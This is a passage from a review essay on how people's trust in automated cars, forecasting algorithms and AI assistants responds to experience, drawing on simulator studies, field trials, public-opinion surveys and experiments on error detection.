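| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Second experiment, unexplained malfunction | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, explained malfunction | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

Trust fell as soon as the unexplained malfunction happened, but it returned to near its old level almost as quickly. A simple calculation can test whether the evidence justified that recovery. Suppose a driver in the first experiment starts with no idea how often the car fails and counts only its manoeuvres. After three successes, she should put the chance that the next one fails at 20 per cent. The malfunction raises this to 33 per cent, one success lowers it to 29, and two more lower it to 22. A driver who has seen seven successes and no malfunction should put it at 11 per cent. By this count,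 drivers who saw the malfunction and drivers who did not should have finished with different opinions of the car's reliability.

The group that had experienced the malfunction finished with slightly higher trust, though the difference could easily be chance. The experiment had too few people to rule out a lasting loss of up to about 0.45 points, which is most of the original drop. The two groups' experience also differed less than the count suggests, because everyone in the first experiment had experienced a malfunction during practice. In the malfunction, the car noticed a problem and stopped safely, so a driver who had feared something worse could reasonably trust it more.

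The explanation in the second experiment seems to have prevented the drop, and it did not significantly lower trust beforehand. However, Kraus and colleagues tested for a drop separately in each group of about a dozen people. Finding a significant drop in only one group is weaker evidence than comparing the two groups directly. If the result holds, it makes sense, because people who already knew that glare could stop the car learned little from seeing it happen.

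*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) tested a more alarming fault. Forty people rode in a simulated automated car, where they could watch videos on a tablet, and rated their trust in the car eight times per drive. On the third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell immediately and recovered fully over time, whether the swerves came early or late in the drive.

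The drivers' attention returned to its old pattern faster than their trust recovered. They looked at the road more when a swerve began and less as soon as it ended, although the researchers had expected them to relax slowly. A driver who has gone back to her video but still says she trusts the car less is relying on it more than her answer suggests.

Drivers' behaviour matched their reported trust more closely on an earlier drive, which combined heavy rain, slight swerves and the threat of losing half the payment. On that drive, the same people reported less trust, took control more often and watched the road more. Because the three conditions occurred together, their effects can't be separated.

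People also have to notice a failure before it can affect their trust. *Under pressure* compared a ransomware message that took over a simulated car's screen with turn signals that silently failed. Trust was lower after the ransomware. Someone busy with another task can easily miss a silent fault, which may be the more dangerous of the two on a motorway.

Averages like these combine people who learn in different ways. Some adjust their trust gradually as evidence comes in, some change it sharply after each success or failure, and some distrust the system throughout. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) argues from earlier research that models of repeated use should allow for such differences. Average trust could stay flat because people learn nothing, or because some gain trust while others lose it.

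### Limits that the car announces

A request to take over is different from a malfunction, because a car that was not designed to handle roadworks is working correctly if it alerts the driver in time. Drivers may still be disappointed if they expected the car to handle them. In Kraus and colleagues' first experiment, trust dipped after the first request and then recovered. After the second request, near the end of the drive, it fell from 5.72 to 5.02 in the group without a malfunction and from 5.99 to 5.50 in the group with one. Only a short automated stretch followed before the final questionnaire, so the experiment could not show whether trust would have recovered again.

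Trust seems to grow over several sessions even when the car announces its limits. Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020), in *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, invited 30 drivers to six sessions, two of them with two-hour drives. The simulated car handed back control at exits, at roadworks, on stretches with poor lane markings and in heavy rain, always with 15 seconds' notice. By the end, the drivers trusted the car more and felt less need to monitor it. They also paid less attention to the road and spent more time on activities that occupied both hands.

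This is a reasonable response to a car that always gives warning. The drivers said the reasons for the requests were obvious and the warnings came in time. They were learning that they did not need to watch for the car's limits themselves, which was true of this car.

Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019), in *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, had 49 people make a simulated half-hour commute on five consecutive days. The car drove itself on the dual carriageway, and they brought phones, books and laptops to use while it did. It normally gave them a minute to prepare before they had to take over. On the fourth day, bad weather caused an emergency handover with an urgent alarm and only ten seconds' notice.

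The emergency did not lower trust that day or the next. Average trust started at 5.4 on a seven-point scale and was highest on the fifth day. Over the same week, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road fell from about a third to less than a fifth.

The drivers had some reason to trust the car, since it had detected the problem and warned them. But the safety of a handover also depends on what the driver does next. On the first day, people drifted more than two metres from the centre of the lane after taking over and were typically still out of position ten seconds later. By the fourth and fifth days, they stayed within the lane, though not in the middle of it. Their growing confidence may therefore have come partly from their own improvement. Large and colleagues could not separate the effect of this improvement from that of the car's performance, because everyone had the same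 car and the same emergency.

### Failures that come without warning

Both of these simulated cars warned the driver before every handover. A simulated car could instead complete five flawless drives and then, on the sixth, drift out of its lane without warning.

She would probably trust the car more after the five good drives, as drivers in Kraus and colleagues' study did when nothing went wrong, and she might react late when it drifted. Her trust would be reasonable, because a car that often failed would probably have failed by then, although five drives can rule out only a very unreliable car.

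A more serious objection to relying on those drives is that none of them included the failure that mattered. The programmers could have left the drift out of the sixth drive, or put in a different fault, and the first five drives and her trust at the end of them would have been the same. The drives gave sound but limited evidence about ordinary driving and no evidence about this particular failure, so any extra trust in the car's ability to handle it would be unwarranted. The passengers in Twente also gained trust without seeing how the car would handle any of the nine situations.

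Suppose a second driver's car reaches five of its limits on each of her five drives and warns her all 25 times. She could reasonably conclude that it usually warns her when she needs to take over. That lesson is useful when the car announces a limit, but it misleads her about failures that come without warning. Practice with handovers might make her quicker to take control or keep her more alert, but it gives her no example of a failure she has to detect herself.

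Researchers at the Technical University of Munich concluded in a review article that trust depends on the order of people's experiences and how good those experiences seem, as well as on the length of use. A randomised experiment could compare the two kinds of practice described above with a third, in which drivers meet one harmless unannounced failure early on. If those drivers later reacted sooner than the other two groups to a different unannounced failure, the kind of failure they had practised with would matter as well as the number of drives.

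### Attention on real roads

On real roads, most drivers with automation have partial automation, which steers and controls speed while the driver must keep watching. A driver who looks away is relying on the system to do more than its makers promised. In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) filmed 29 people, in groups of ten, ten and nine, who drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car's Pilot Assist system keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead and keeps the car centred in its lane.

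In the last two weeks, drivers were more likely to have both hands off the wheel, or to be busy with something else, when they used Pilot Assist than when they drove manually. In two of the three groups, this behaviour with Pilot Assist also became more common in the second half of the month. The third group did it often from the start. Reagan and colleagues also found more distraction with Pilot Assist in the later weeks of an earlier four-week trial, published in 2021.

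If the drivers had only got used to the cameras, they should have become more distracted in manual driving too, so the comparison with manual driving makes that explanation less likely. Other explanations remain possible. For example, people may switch on Pilot Assist when traffic is light, and they might look at their phones more in light traffic anyway.

Reagan and colleagues suggest that the third group relaxed so early because its members may have spent more of their time on roads where the system works well. That fits the simulator results, including those of Li and colleagues, in which people with the more reliable system reported being less aware of their surroundings. But this explanation was proposed after the fact, and the group had only nine people.

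A driver may also go a month without seeing a rare failure, just as a hundred good freeway rides may not include a new construction closure. She may be right that the system follows lanes well and still be wrong to look away, because partial automation depends on her to catch the cases it doesn't handle.

Drivers learn how much inattention a car's system allows. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, followed 14 people for a month as they used Tesla's Autopilot, a partially automated system, for the first time. When a driver seems inattentive, the car displays reminders that become more urgent. If the driver doesn't respond, the car eventually slows down and locks them out of the system. Over the month, drivers responded to the reminders faster, so fewer reminders escalated. They also looked away from the road more and spent longer on other activities,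 which set off more first reminders. Drivers were locked out 16 times in total, though this became less frequent.

Drivers soon learned from experience how long they could look away, because the reminders came promptly and often, and ignoring them had a clear consequence. They had much less opportunity to learn when Autopilot would make a dangerous mistake. A driver who answers every reminder in time may believe she is supervising the car properly, but the reminders depend only on her attention, not on whether the car is about to make an error.

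None of these field studies varied the system's reliability, so they cannot establish how much of the growth in reliance was due to good performance. They do show that reliance can grow where it should not. The UK government's research review, *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, reports that many drivers had a limited understanding of their responsibilities and overestimated what such systems could do. It also found that misplaced trust made drivers less attentive and slower to respond.

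### Giving up on a better system

People can also trust a system too little after using it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well applicants to a business school would do there. Participants chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Those who had first seen the model's errors in practice forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not seen it perform, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster.

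The model's errors showed that it was imperfect, but the right choice depended on whether it was better than the alternative, which is easy to forget while watching mistakes. If a model misses badly on 40 of 100 forecasts and the person using it misses badly on 50, she will see both fail often and will have to keep count to notice which is better. The participants also lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made similar errors. This makes some sense if they expected the human to learn from mistakes and the model to repeat them, but it still led many to choose the worse forecaster.

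Later research has confirmed part of this finding and narrowed it. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) found no general preference for human advice, but after bad advice, people reduced their use of the computer's advice more than a human's. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm. Those participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, so the results are compatible. People may start out willing to use an algorithm and lose that willingness when they see it fail.

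The aversion is also fairly easy to reduce in some settings. In 2018 Dietvorst and colleagues reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Having some control seems to have mattered more than how much they had. This control helps people accept a good model, but it might also make them comfortable with a bad one, and increased use alone would not show which had happened.

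Trust recovered in the driving experiments, while many people abandoned the forecasting model. Several differences between the settings may explain this. A forecast is almost always a little wrong, so people who watch a model see many errors, while Kraus and colleagues' drivers saw one malfunction among a series of good manoeuvres. The forecasters also chose whether to use the model soon after watching it, whereas the drivers stayed in the car and saw it perform well again. Taking back control would also have interrupted the drivers' game, and people may forgive a machine's errors when the alternative is inconvenient, even if its record does not justify doing so.

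Trusting a system too little or too much can make it harder to see the evidence that would correct the mistake. A person who stops using an algorithm no longer sees whether it would have done better, just as the Dalhousie participants seem to have missed their adviser's improvement. A driver who stops watching the road still gets home each evening but doesn't see the near misses that might have made her more careful.

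## Public attitudes as AI becomes familiar

Most people form their opinion of AI outside experiments, from the tools they use and what they hear about AI. Surveys of these opinions seem to conflict. Within a single survey, people who use AI more tend to trust it more, but over several years a population can become more familiar with AI and like it less.

### Trust among users and in the population

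Edelman, a public relations firm that sells advice on trust, polled people in five countries in late 2025. Trust in AI ranged from 87 per cent in China to 32 per cent in the United States. In four of the countries, employees who said AI had helped them find solutions at work were 26 to 46 percentage points more likely to trust it than those who said it had made no difference. Edelman concluded that trust in AI grows with use, and recommended training programmes, pilot projects and open demonstrations.

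These figures compare people who found AI helpful with people who didn't, so we can learn little from them about the amount of use. An employee who used AI every day and got nothing from it would be in the less trusting group. We would expect this gap if trust depended on how well the tools work, but people who already trust AI may also be quicker to call it helpful.

Edelman also reports that only 18 per cent of people who reject AI have had a bad experience with it, and suggests that their distrust is largely "anticipatory or imagined". But people who reject AI probably use it less, so they have fewer chances to have a bad experience. They may also have good reasons for distrust that don't come from personal use. For example, a passenger can learn more about a driverless car from the fleet's crash record than from her own rides.

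Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks attitudes over time, using its surveys with Bentley University. In 2026, 70 per cent of Americans called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 per cent in 2024. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to 39 per cent in 2026. Among adults under 30 it reached 47 per cent, up from 27 per cent two years earlier.

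Opinion worsened in 2026, but only to its 2023 level, and one year's fall does not establish a steady decline. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 31 to 27 per cent, but stayed above its 2023 and 2024 levels. Still, if familiarity reliably made people more favourable towards AI, the under-30s should not have become less favourable so quickly while their familiarity was growing.

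### How both results can be true

People choose whether to use AI, and those who trust it are more likely to start. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, 20 use AI. Fourteen of the users trust it, and so do 32 of the 80 non-users. A year later, another 40 have started using it, perhaps because their employers asked them to. Twenty of these new users trust AI, as do 12 of the 40 people who still don't use it.

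| | Users who trust AI | Non-users who trust AI | Everyone who trusts AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 14 of 20 (70%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 46 of 100 |
| Second year, if nobody changes their mind | 34 of 60 (57%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 46 of 100 |
| Second year, after bad news | 28 of 60 (47%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 36 of 100 |

In the middle row, average trust has fallen among both users and non-users, although nobody has changed their mind. The newcomers trust AI less than the early users do, so they lower the average among users. They trust it more than the people who still don't use it, so their leaving lowers the average among non-users.

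In the last row, news about job losses has led six users and four non-users to stop trusting AI. Use has tripled and trust has fallen by ten points, yet users are still more than twice as likely as non-users to trust AI. Using AI has not changed anyone's trust in this example, but the totals would be the same if using it had led five people to start trusting it and the news had led eleven users, instead of six, to stop. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026), an analysis of American polling data, acknowledges that a survey taken at one time cannot distinguish people whose attitudes led them to use AI from people whose use changed their attitudes.

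Something like the last row seems to have happened with AI in healthcare. *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI* reports surveys from before and after ChatGPT's public release. Opinion overall became more cautious, but among people who had been undecided, those who had tried ChatGPT were more likely to have come to see benefits. Following people over time makes this better evidence than a single poll, but the participants chose whether to try ChatGPT.

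Bad news can affect people whether or not they use AI. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62 to 75 per cent. Finding a chatbot excellent could itself make a student more worried about jobs.

Americans' opinion of AI's abilities has improved somewhat since 2023, while the share who think it does more harm than good has ended up almost where it started. Gallup found that they had become less likely to say that AI performs worse than people at driving a car (down seven points), giving financial advice (down six) and giving medical advice (down five). Most of those who changed their view now thought AI was about as good as people rather than better.

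Researchers can confuse opinions of one tool with opinions of AI in general. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people used a chatbot. Their trust in automation averaged 3.57 before the session, and their trust in the chatbot averaged 3.85 afterwards. The researchers inferred that using the chatbot had increased trust. But a person can trust one chatbot more than automation in general without having changed her mind about either.

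### Support for four uses of AI

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) examined whether familiarity with AI is associated with support for particular uses of it. The study analysed surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT. The 2020 survey measured familiarity on a scale from 0 to 5. People scored points for using AI at home or at work, for recognising that they used algorithms when a service such as Netflix suggested films, and for answering two questions about AI correctly.

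People with high scores were more supportive of autonomous vehicles (by 9 per cent), autonomous surgery (10 per cent) and automated cyber defence (6 per cent) than people with low scores. Support for autonomous weapons did not rise significantly with the score. Horowitz and colleagues had expected this, because the public knows such weapons mainly from films and from campaigns against them, and has almost no experience using them.

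The parts of the score gave less consistent results when taken separately. People who used AI at home or at work were more supportive of weapons as well as vehicles and surgery, but not significantly more supportive of cyber defence. Answering the knowledge questions correctly was not associated with support for any of the four uses, though the questions may have been too hard to distinguish people who knew something about AI from those who didn't.

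Someone who lets Netflix choose her films learns nothing from it about how often a surgical robot makes mistakes. If she supports robotic surgery because the film suggestions are good, she would support a worse robot just as much. Or she may like new technology in general, which would explain both her use of Netflix's suggestions and her support for robotic surgery.

Horowitz and colleagues also found that 42 per cent of people who had never used ride-hailing apps supported autonomous vehicles, compared with more than 60 per cent of those who had. The difference remained after they controlled for age, education and familiarity with AI. They suggest that people who have already let someone else drive them find it easier to let a machine do so. Even if so, riding with a human driver gives them no evidence of how well a computer drives.

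People were also more willing to support autonomous vehicles as a policy than to ride in them. In 2020, support averaged 2.41 on a four-point scale and willingness to ride averaged 2.19. Support for the military uses fell between the two surveys. *COVID-19 and public support for autonomous technologies*, which uses the same data, reports a drop from 40.7 to 31 per cent for weapons and from 57.6 to 47.3 per cent for cyber defence.

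### Developers, who often see the errors

Software developers use AI heavily and can often run the code it writes to see whether it works. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys them every year. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that 44 per cent used AI tools in 2023, 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025.

Developers' trust in AI tools fell while their use of them rose. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025) reports that the share who trusted the accuracy of AI's output fell from 43 per cent in 2024 to 33 per cent in 2025. Over the same year, the share who distrusted it rose from 31 to 46 per cent, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

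Developers complained of code that was "almost right, but not quite", and many spent more time fixing it than they had expected, so their distrust was at least partly a response to errors they had seen. But AI models got better at programming during that year, which means worse tools probably don't explain the fall in trust. Developers may have begun to give AI harder tasks. Or, like the newcomers in the imaginary town, the people who started using AI in 2025 may have been more sceptical than earlier users.

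Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that more than 87 per cent of developers had some trust in AI's output, up from 31 per cent the year before (slightly below The Decoder's figure for that year). However, this apparent rise coincided with a change in the possible answers. Developers now chose the statement that best described when they trusted AI.

| When developers trust AI's output (2026) | Share |
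|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 7% |

Stack Overflow's 2025 and 2026 percentages can't show how much trust changed. A developer who checks everything might have said in 2025 that she distrusted AI's accuracy, but in 2026 she could choose the top row and Stack Overflow would count her as trusting it.

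The 2026 answers are more useful as evidence about reliance. Nearly half of these developers trust output that they can easily check, and those who do check it are not relying on it. Only 7 per cent extend their trust to important decisions. Their use of AI also varies with the task. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67 per cent of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, while 20 per cent use it to deploy, run or repair systems that customers depend on. People with well-calibrated trust might behave this way, but nobody measured how reliable the tools were at each task.

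General attitudes changed much less than trust did. More than 70 per cent of developers were positive about AI tools in 2023 and 2024, about 60 per cent in 2025 and 62 per cent in 2026. Daily users were more positive than the rest in 2026, at 71 per cent, but this may be partly because developers who dislike AI have less reason to use it every day. *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (Our World in Data, 2026) notes that respondents choose to take part and come mainly through Stack Overflow's own website and mailing list, so they may not represent developers in general.

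### Familiarity without knowledge

The 70 per cent in Gallup's survey rated their own knowledge, which nobody tested. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may feel knowledgeable about AI without knowing how the chatbot produces its answers or where it tends to go wrong.

People who do better on tests of AI knowledge may even be less enthusiastic about AI. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report a comparison of countries and six further studies in which people who knew less about AI were typically more open to using it. They attribute this to a greater tendency to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it does something that seems to require human qualities, not to beliefs that AI is more capable, more ethical or less dangerous. They suggest that companies could benefit from preserving this aura of magic.

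If awe is the reason, this openness depends little on how reliable the AI is. A user awed by a chatbot's poem would feel the same way if the chatbot got drug doses wrong more often. But people can be open to a tool without trusting it, so the finding does not establish that people who know less about AI also trust its answers more.

*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed one of the studies, in which 401 Americans took a 17-question test and reported how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months. The original researchers had averaged the five answers. Inouzhe Valdes reproduced their result, then separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds (image generators, productivity tools, design services and health apps).

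For the other four, a person who scored one standard deviation higher on the test had 0.68 times the odds of having used a given tool. If 30 per cent of average scorers had tried it, about 23 per cent of those higher scorers would have. For writing assistants, the link was weak and could easily have been chance (p = 0.387). It became statistically significant when Inouzhe Valdes used the original study's control variables, so the analysis does not rule out a link. It does suggest that people in this study who knew less had mostly tried a wider range of AI products, which is narrower than being more open to AI in general.

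By contrast, *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe and found that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic about it, though they can also be more concerned about certain risks. The findings are compatible, because a person can expect AI to do a lot of good and still see no need for an AI meditation app. The effect of knowledge may also depend on what people know. For example, learning that chatbots invent references is a reason to trust them less with references, but not with spelling.

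### Experiments that assign people to use AI

Researchers can remove the effect of self-selection by randomly assigning who uses AI. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had 1,041 working-age adults in the UK improve an email, judge which of two texts was more persuasive and answer questions about a complicated passage. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the others not to. Afterwards, people in the ChatGPT group were more likely to see AI as good for themselves and for society, and less likely to see it as a threat to humanity or to want the government to limit its use. They were no more worried about their own jobs than the others were.

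The researchers had predicted that using AI would make attitudes more negative, so wishful analysis is unlikely to explain the result. The study is also much better evidence than Edelman's poll that use itself can improve attitudes. However, everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, so it cannot show how people who avoid AI would react.

Some of these changes were better justified than others. Someone who used AI to improve an email has learned that it can be useful to her. But half an hour of office tasks provides almost no evidence about whether AI threatens humanity, and the people who became less worried about that were probably generalizing from a good impression of one tool.

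Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues (2025), in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, found less of this spillover. In April 2023, some of their 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot and the rest did not. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot, and they enjoyed it more. It also gave them a more critical and realistic view of what the chatbot could do. They became less afraid of AI in medicine too, but not of more abstract or speculative uses, and they were no more hopeful about what AI could do for society.

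Experience of AI need not change political opinions either. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv in which more than 1,500 workers received tasks from either a human manager or an algorithm. Working for the algorithm affected their job satisfaction and performance, but neither good nor bad experiences of it changed their views on using AI in areas such as policing and welfare. Being managed by an algorithm is very different from using a chatbot, so the result does not contradict Haslberger and colleagues.

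How people use a chatbot also affects their attitudes to AI. In *Use matters*, Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski (2025) had people use ChatGPT in three 20-minute laboratory sessions. Using it increased their acceptance of AI, and the increase was greater when they explored it with guidance and without a practical task. Guided exploration of this kind also encouraged faith that technology can solve all major problems, including uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

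Everyone who used ChatGPT in that experiment had the same system, so its reliability cannot explain why one kind of use raised acceptance more than another. People with a practical task may have noticed more of its errors, because a task gives them something to check the answers against. Exploring may also have shown people abilities that a narrow task would not have shown. Either way, a company could increase acceptance by changing what people do in a session, without improving the product.

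None of these experiments compared a more accurate chatbot with a less accurate one, so they don't show how much of the improvement in attitudes depended on the chatbot's accuracy. The experiments by Haslberger, Schmidt and their colleagues also date from 2023, when chatbots were new to many people. If the mere-exposure effect contributed to the gains, it should be smaller for people who now use AI every day, since the first few exposures matter most. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* notes that people may come to see more risk to their own jobs as companies use AI more widely. A repeat of the British experiment today could therefore find that the people who used AI were more worried about their jobs, especially if it did their tasks well.

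## Why practice with an AI assistant may not teach its reliability

Half an hour with ChatGPT can improve people's attitude to AI, but after a year of using an assistant they ought to know how often it is wrong, which is more useful. Mere-exposure experiments are a poor guide to whether they will, because an AI assistant differs in four ways from the nonsense words Zajonc showed people. Those words looked the same at every showing, brought people no gain or loss, meant nothing to them beforehand and had no task to perform.

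### How an assistant differs from a nonsense word

Repeated exposure could make people fonder of the things about an assistant that stay the same, such as its name, screen layout and tone. But its answers vary, even when two people ask the same question, and the company sometimes replaces the model that produces them. After a replacement, a user can still like the name, but what he has learned about the assistant's errors may be out of date.

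Suppose a man has checked 100 of an assistant's answers and found two wrong, and an update then raises the error rate from 2 to 6 per cent. He has a 29 per cent chance (0.94²⁰) of finding no mistakes in the next 20 answers he checks. If he checks 50 and finds three wrong, his running total is five errors in 150, or 3.3 per cent, little more than half the new rate. He should restart his count after the update, but he can do that only if he knows about it.

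Using an assistant also brings rewards and harms, and the rewards usually come first. A student who gets a usable summary in ten seconds has a good reason to like the assistant that doesn't depend on repetition. If the summary left out an important point, she may find out weeks later in an exam, or never.

People may also think an answer is more reliable because it pleases them. Lee (2024), in *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction*, had 238 people fill in questionnaires about astrology and personality and play a simulated investment game. They then received fictitious predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from personality psychology. The half who received positive predictions rated them as more valid, reliable and useful than the half who received negative ones. Participants couldn't know how their investments would turn out, so they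 had no good reason to call the positive predictions more reliable, although a favourable description may have fitted more of them, which would give them some grounds for agreeing with it. Lee also found that people who believed the AI's predictions tended to believe the astrological ones.

Almost everyone has an opinion of AI before they first use an assistant. These opinions don't necessarily prevent the mere-exposure effect, since the women who thought they were looking at criminals still came to like the faces more. Daily use probably matters more than prior opinions, because most of the gain in liking comes from the first few exposures.

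The biggest difference is that an assistant can do its job well or badly, so people can base their trust on its performance, which is a better guide than familiarity. They do, but they also rely on cues unrelated to performance. Bach, Khan and colleagues (2022) reviewed 23 studies in *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* and found that trust depended on correct predictions and on doing tasks well repeatedly. Trust in virtual agents also rose when they smiled, showed interest in the user or had a lower-pitched voice, all of which a developer could build into a worse agent.

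### A week with a learning assistant

Researchers in Vienna came close to running the two-way test for warranted trust on an assistant, by varying both how well it worked and how long people used it. In the summer of 2021, they had 171 people prepare for seven quizzes on seven working days. Each day the participants received a text about technology, and an assistant recommended the parts worth studying. The researchers told them that language-processing software chose these parts, but picked the parts themselves so that they could decide when the assistant failed.

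The assistant gave 89 people only good recommendations and gave the other 82 one bad recommendation, on the fourth day. Some people in each group could read an explanation of how the assistant worked and, if it had failed, of what had gone wrong. After every quiz, participants rated their trust on a scale up to 100, answering questions such as what percentage of the time the assistant had performed exactly as instructed.

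| Group | People | Day 3 | Day 4 (the fault) | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, explanation | 37 | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| No fault, no explanation | 52 | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |
| Fault, explanation | 46 | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Fault, no explanation | 36 | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |

Trust averaged about 85 after the first quiz, whether or not people had access to an explanation, which left little room for a week of practice to raise it. People had used the assistant only once by then, so their high trust can't have come from experience with it. The researchers suspect that people trusted it from the start because of its connection with a university.

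The fault lowered trust by about ten points among people with an explanation and nine among those without. Trust scores in the group without an explanation then closely matched the assistant's record. After the fault, three of its four recommendations had been good (75 per cent), and this group gave it 76. A day later, four of five had been good (80 per cent), and they gave it 80. They probably weren't counting good recommendations, though, because on the third day, when its record was still perfect, they had given it only 85.

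Trust recovered by 11.4 points the next day among people who could read an explanation, and by 3.9 points among the others. The researchers had predicted a larger increase with explanations, and the difference between the increases was significant (p < 0.05). However, they concluded that explanations had not significantly helped, because the two groups' scores on the fifth day did not differ significantly. Their data therefore support the prediction better than they acknowledged.

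The explanation included a scripted notice that one of the language models had malfunctioned and that the problem had been solved. Participants would have read the same notice on the fourth day, and received the same good recommendation on the fifth, even if the fault had been due to return a week later. Any trust the notice added therefore did not depend on an actual repair. A similar notice from a company that reported its faults and repairs honestly could give users real information.

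The experiment is an incomplete test of warranted trust. The two versions of the assistant were identical for three days and differed by one recommendation in seven overall, so the experiment shows how people respond to a single failure. It can't show whether a week of practice would also have built trust in an assistant that failed every other day. The failure was also easy to detect, because people took a quiz on the text that same day, which many real users don't get, and some had read the full text to check the recommendations.

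It is hard to keep people in an experiment like this for long. The researchers first tried it over seven weeks, and 62 of the 75 participants dropped out. Those who stay may be the people who like the assistant most, so trust could seem to grow with use even if it doesn't.

### Judging a model from a few answers

Even a user who remembers every mistake has seen the assistant do only some of the things she might ask of it. She has to guess about the rest, and she may guess as she would about a person. Someone who can solve differential equations can nearly always add up a restaurant bill, so a user who sees an assistant solve them may assume it can add up the bill too.

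In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people generalising in this way from what a language model had got right or wrong, across 79 tasks from two standard sets of test questions for AI. People's guesses were consistent enough for software to predict them, but the models' abilities did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

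That seems impossible until one considers how many questions each model gets. The figures in this example are invented.

| Out of 100 questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it would answer correctly | 60 | 85 |
| Questions the user trusts it with | 20 | 80 |
| Right and wrong answers to those | 19 and 1 | 70 and 10 |
| Accuracy on those | 95% | 87.5% |
| Net gain if a mistake costs as much as a right answer earns | 18 | 60 |
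| Net gain if a mistake costs ten times as much | 9 | −30 |

The weaker model made mistakes so often that the user became cautious and kept to questions it could handle. The stronger model impressed her, so she used it widely, including on questions where it failed. She benefits from this wider use when mistakes do little harm, but when they do serious harm, she would have been better off with the weaker model or a more accurate idea of where the stronger one fails.

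Current models fail on far fewer questions of this kind than GPT-4, which is now old, but their remaining failures are not necessarily easier to predict. As failures become rarer, users have fewer examples to teach them where the model fails, and more successes that encourage them to try it on something new.

Participants in *Learning to Trust* learned even a counterintuitive pattern of errors, but they found out each time whether the AI was right. Outside the laboratory, people don't get that feedback on most of an assistant's answers.

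### Errors that users do not notice

Practice alone can teach a user only how often she notices errors, which is the assistant's error rate multiplied by the share of errors she notices. If the assistant gets 10 per cent of its answers wrong and she notices one error in three, she will put its error rate at about 3 per cent. More practice will not correct this estimate. She will notice about 10 of the 30 errors in 300 answers, and about 100 of the 300 errors in 3,000 answers, so she will become more confident in the same wrong figure.

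An update can make an assistant seem more reliable when it has become less reliable. Suppose the old version was wrong 10 per cent of the time and a user noticed 60 per cent of its errors, so she saw mistakes in 6 per cent of answers. The new version is wrong 12 per cent of the time, but its errors are more plausible and she notices only a quarter of them. She now sees mistakes in 3 per cent of answers and concludes that the error rate has halved.

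Language models make this more likely because they write well. A nonsense word becomes easier to take in with repetition, which is one explanation of the mere-exposure effect, but a language model's prose is easy to read the first time. *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people reacted strongly to clumsy machine translation but much less to fluent translation that failed to convey the full meaning.

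Their own experiment tested whether people recognise a more faithful translation when they can see the original beside it. The 306 participants used a translation tool called TransLingo on either simple stories or difficult literary and philosophical prose. A language model wrote one version of each translation to be easy to read, and the researchers revised the other to keep more of the original.

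With the simple stories, people rated the more faithful translation higher and trusted the tool more. With the difficult prose, neither rating differed reliably between versions. Under Jacovi and colleagues' test, at least part of the trust in the simple condition was warranted, because it changed with the quality of the translation, but there was no sign of this in the difficult condition. People who need help with a difficult text may therefore be the least able to tell whether its translation is faithful.

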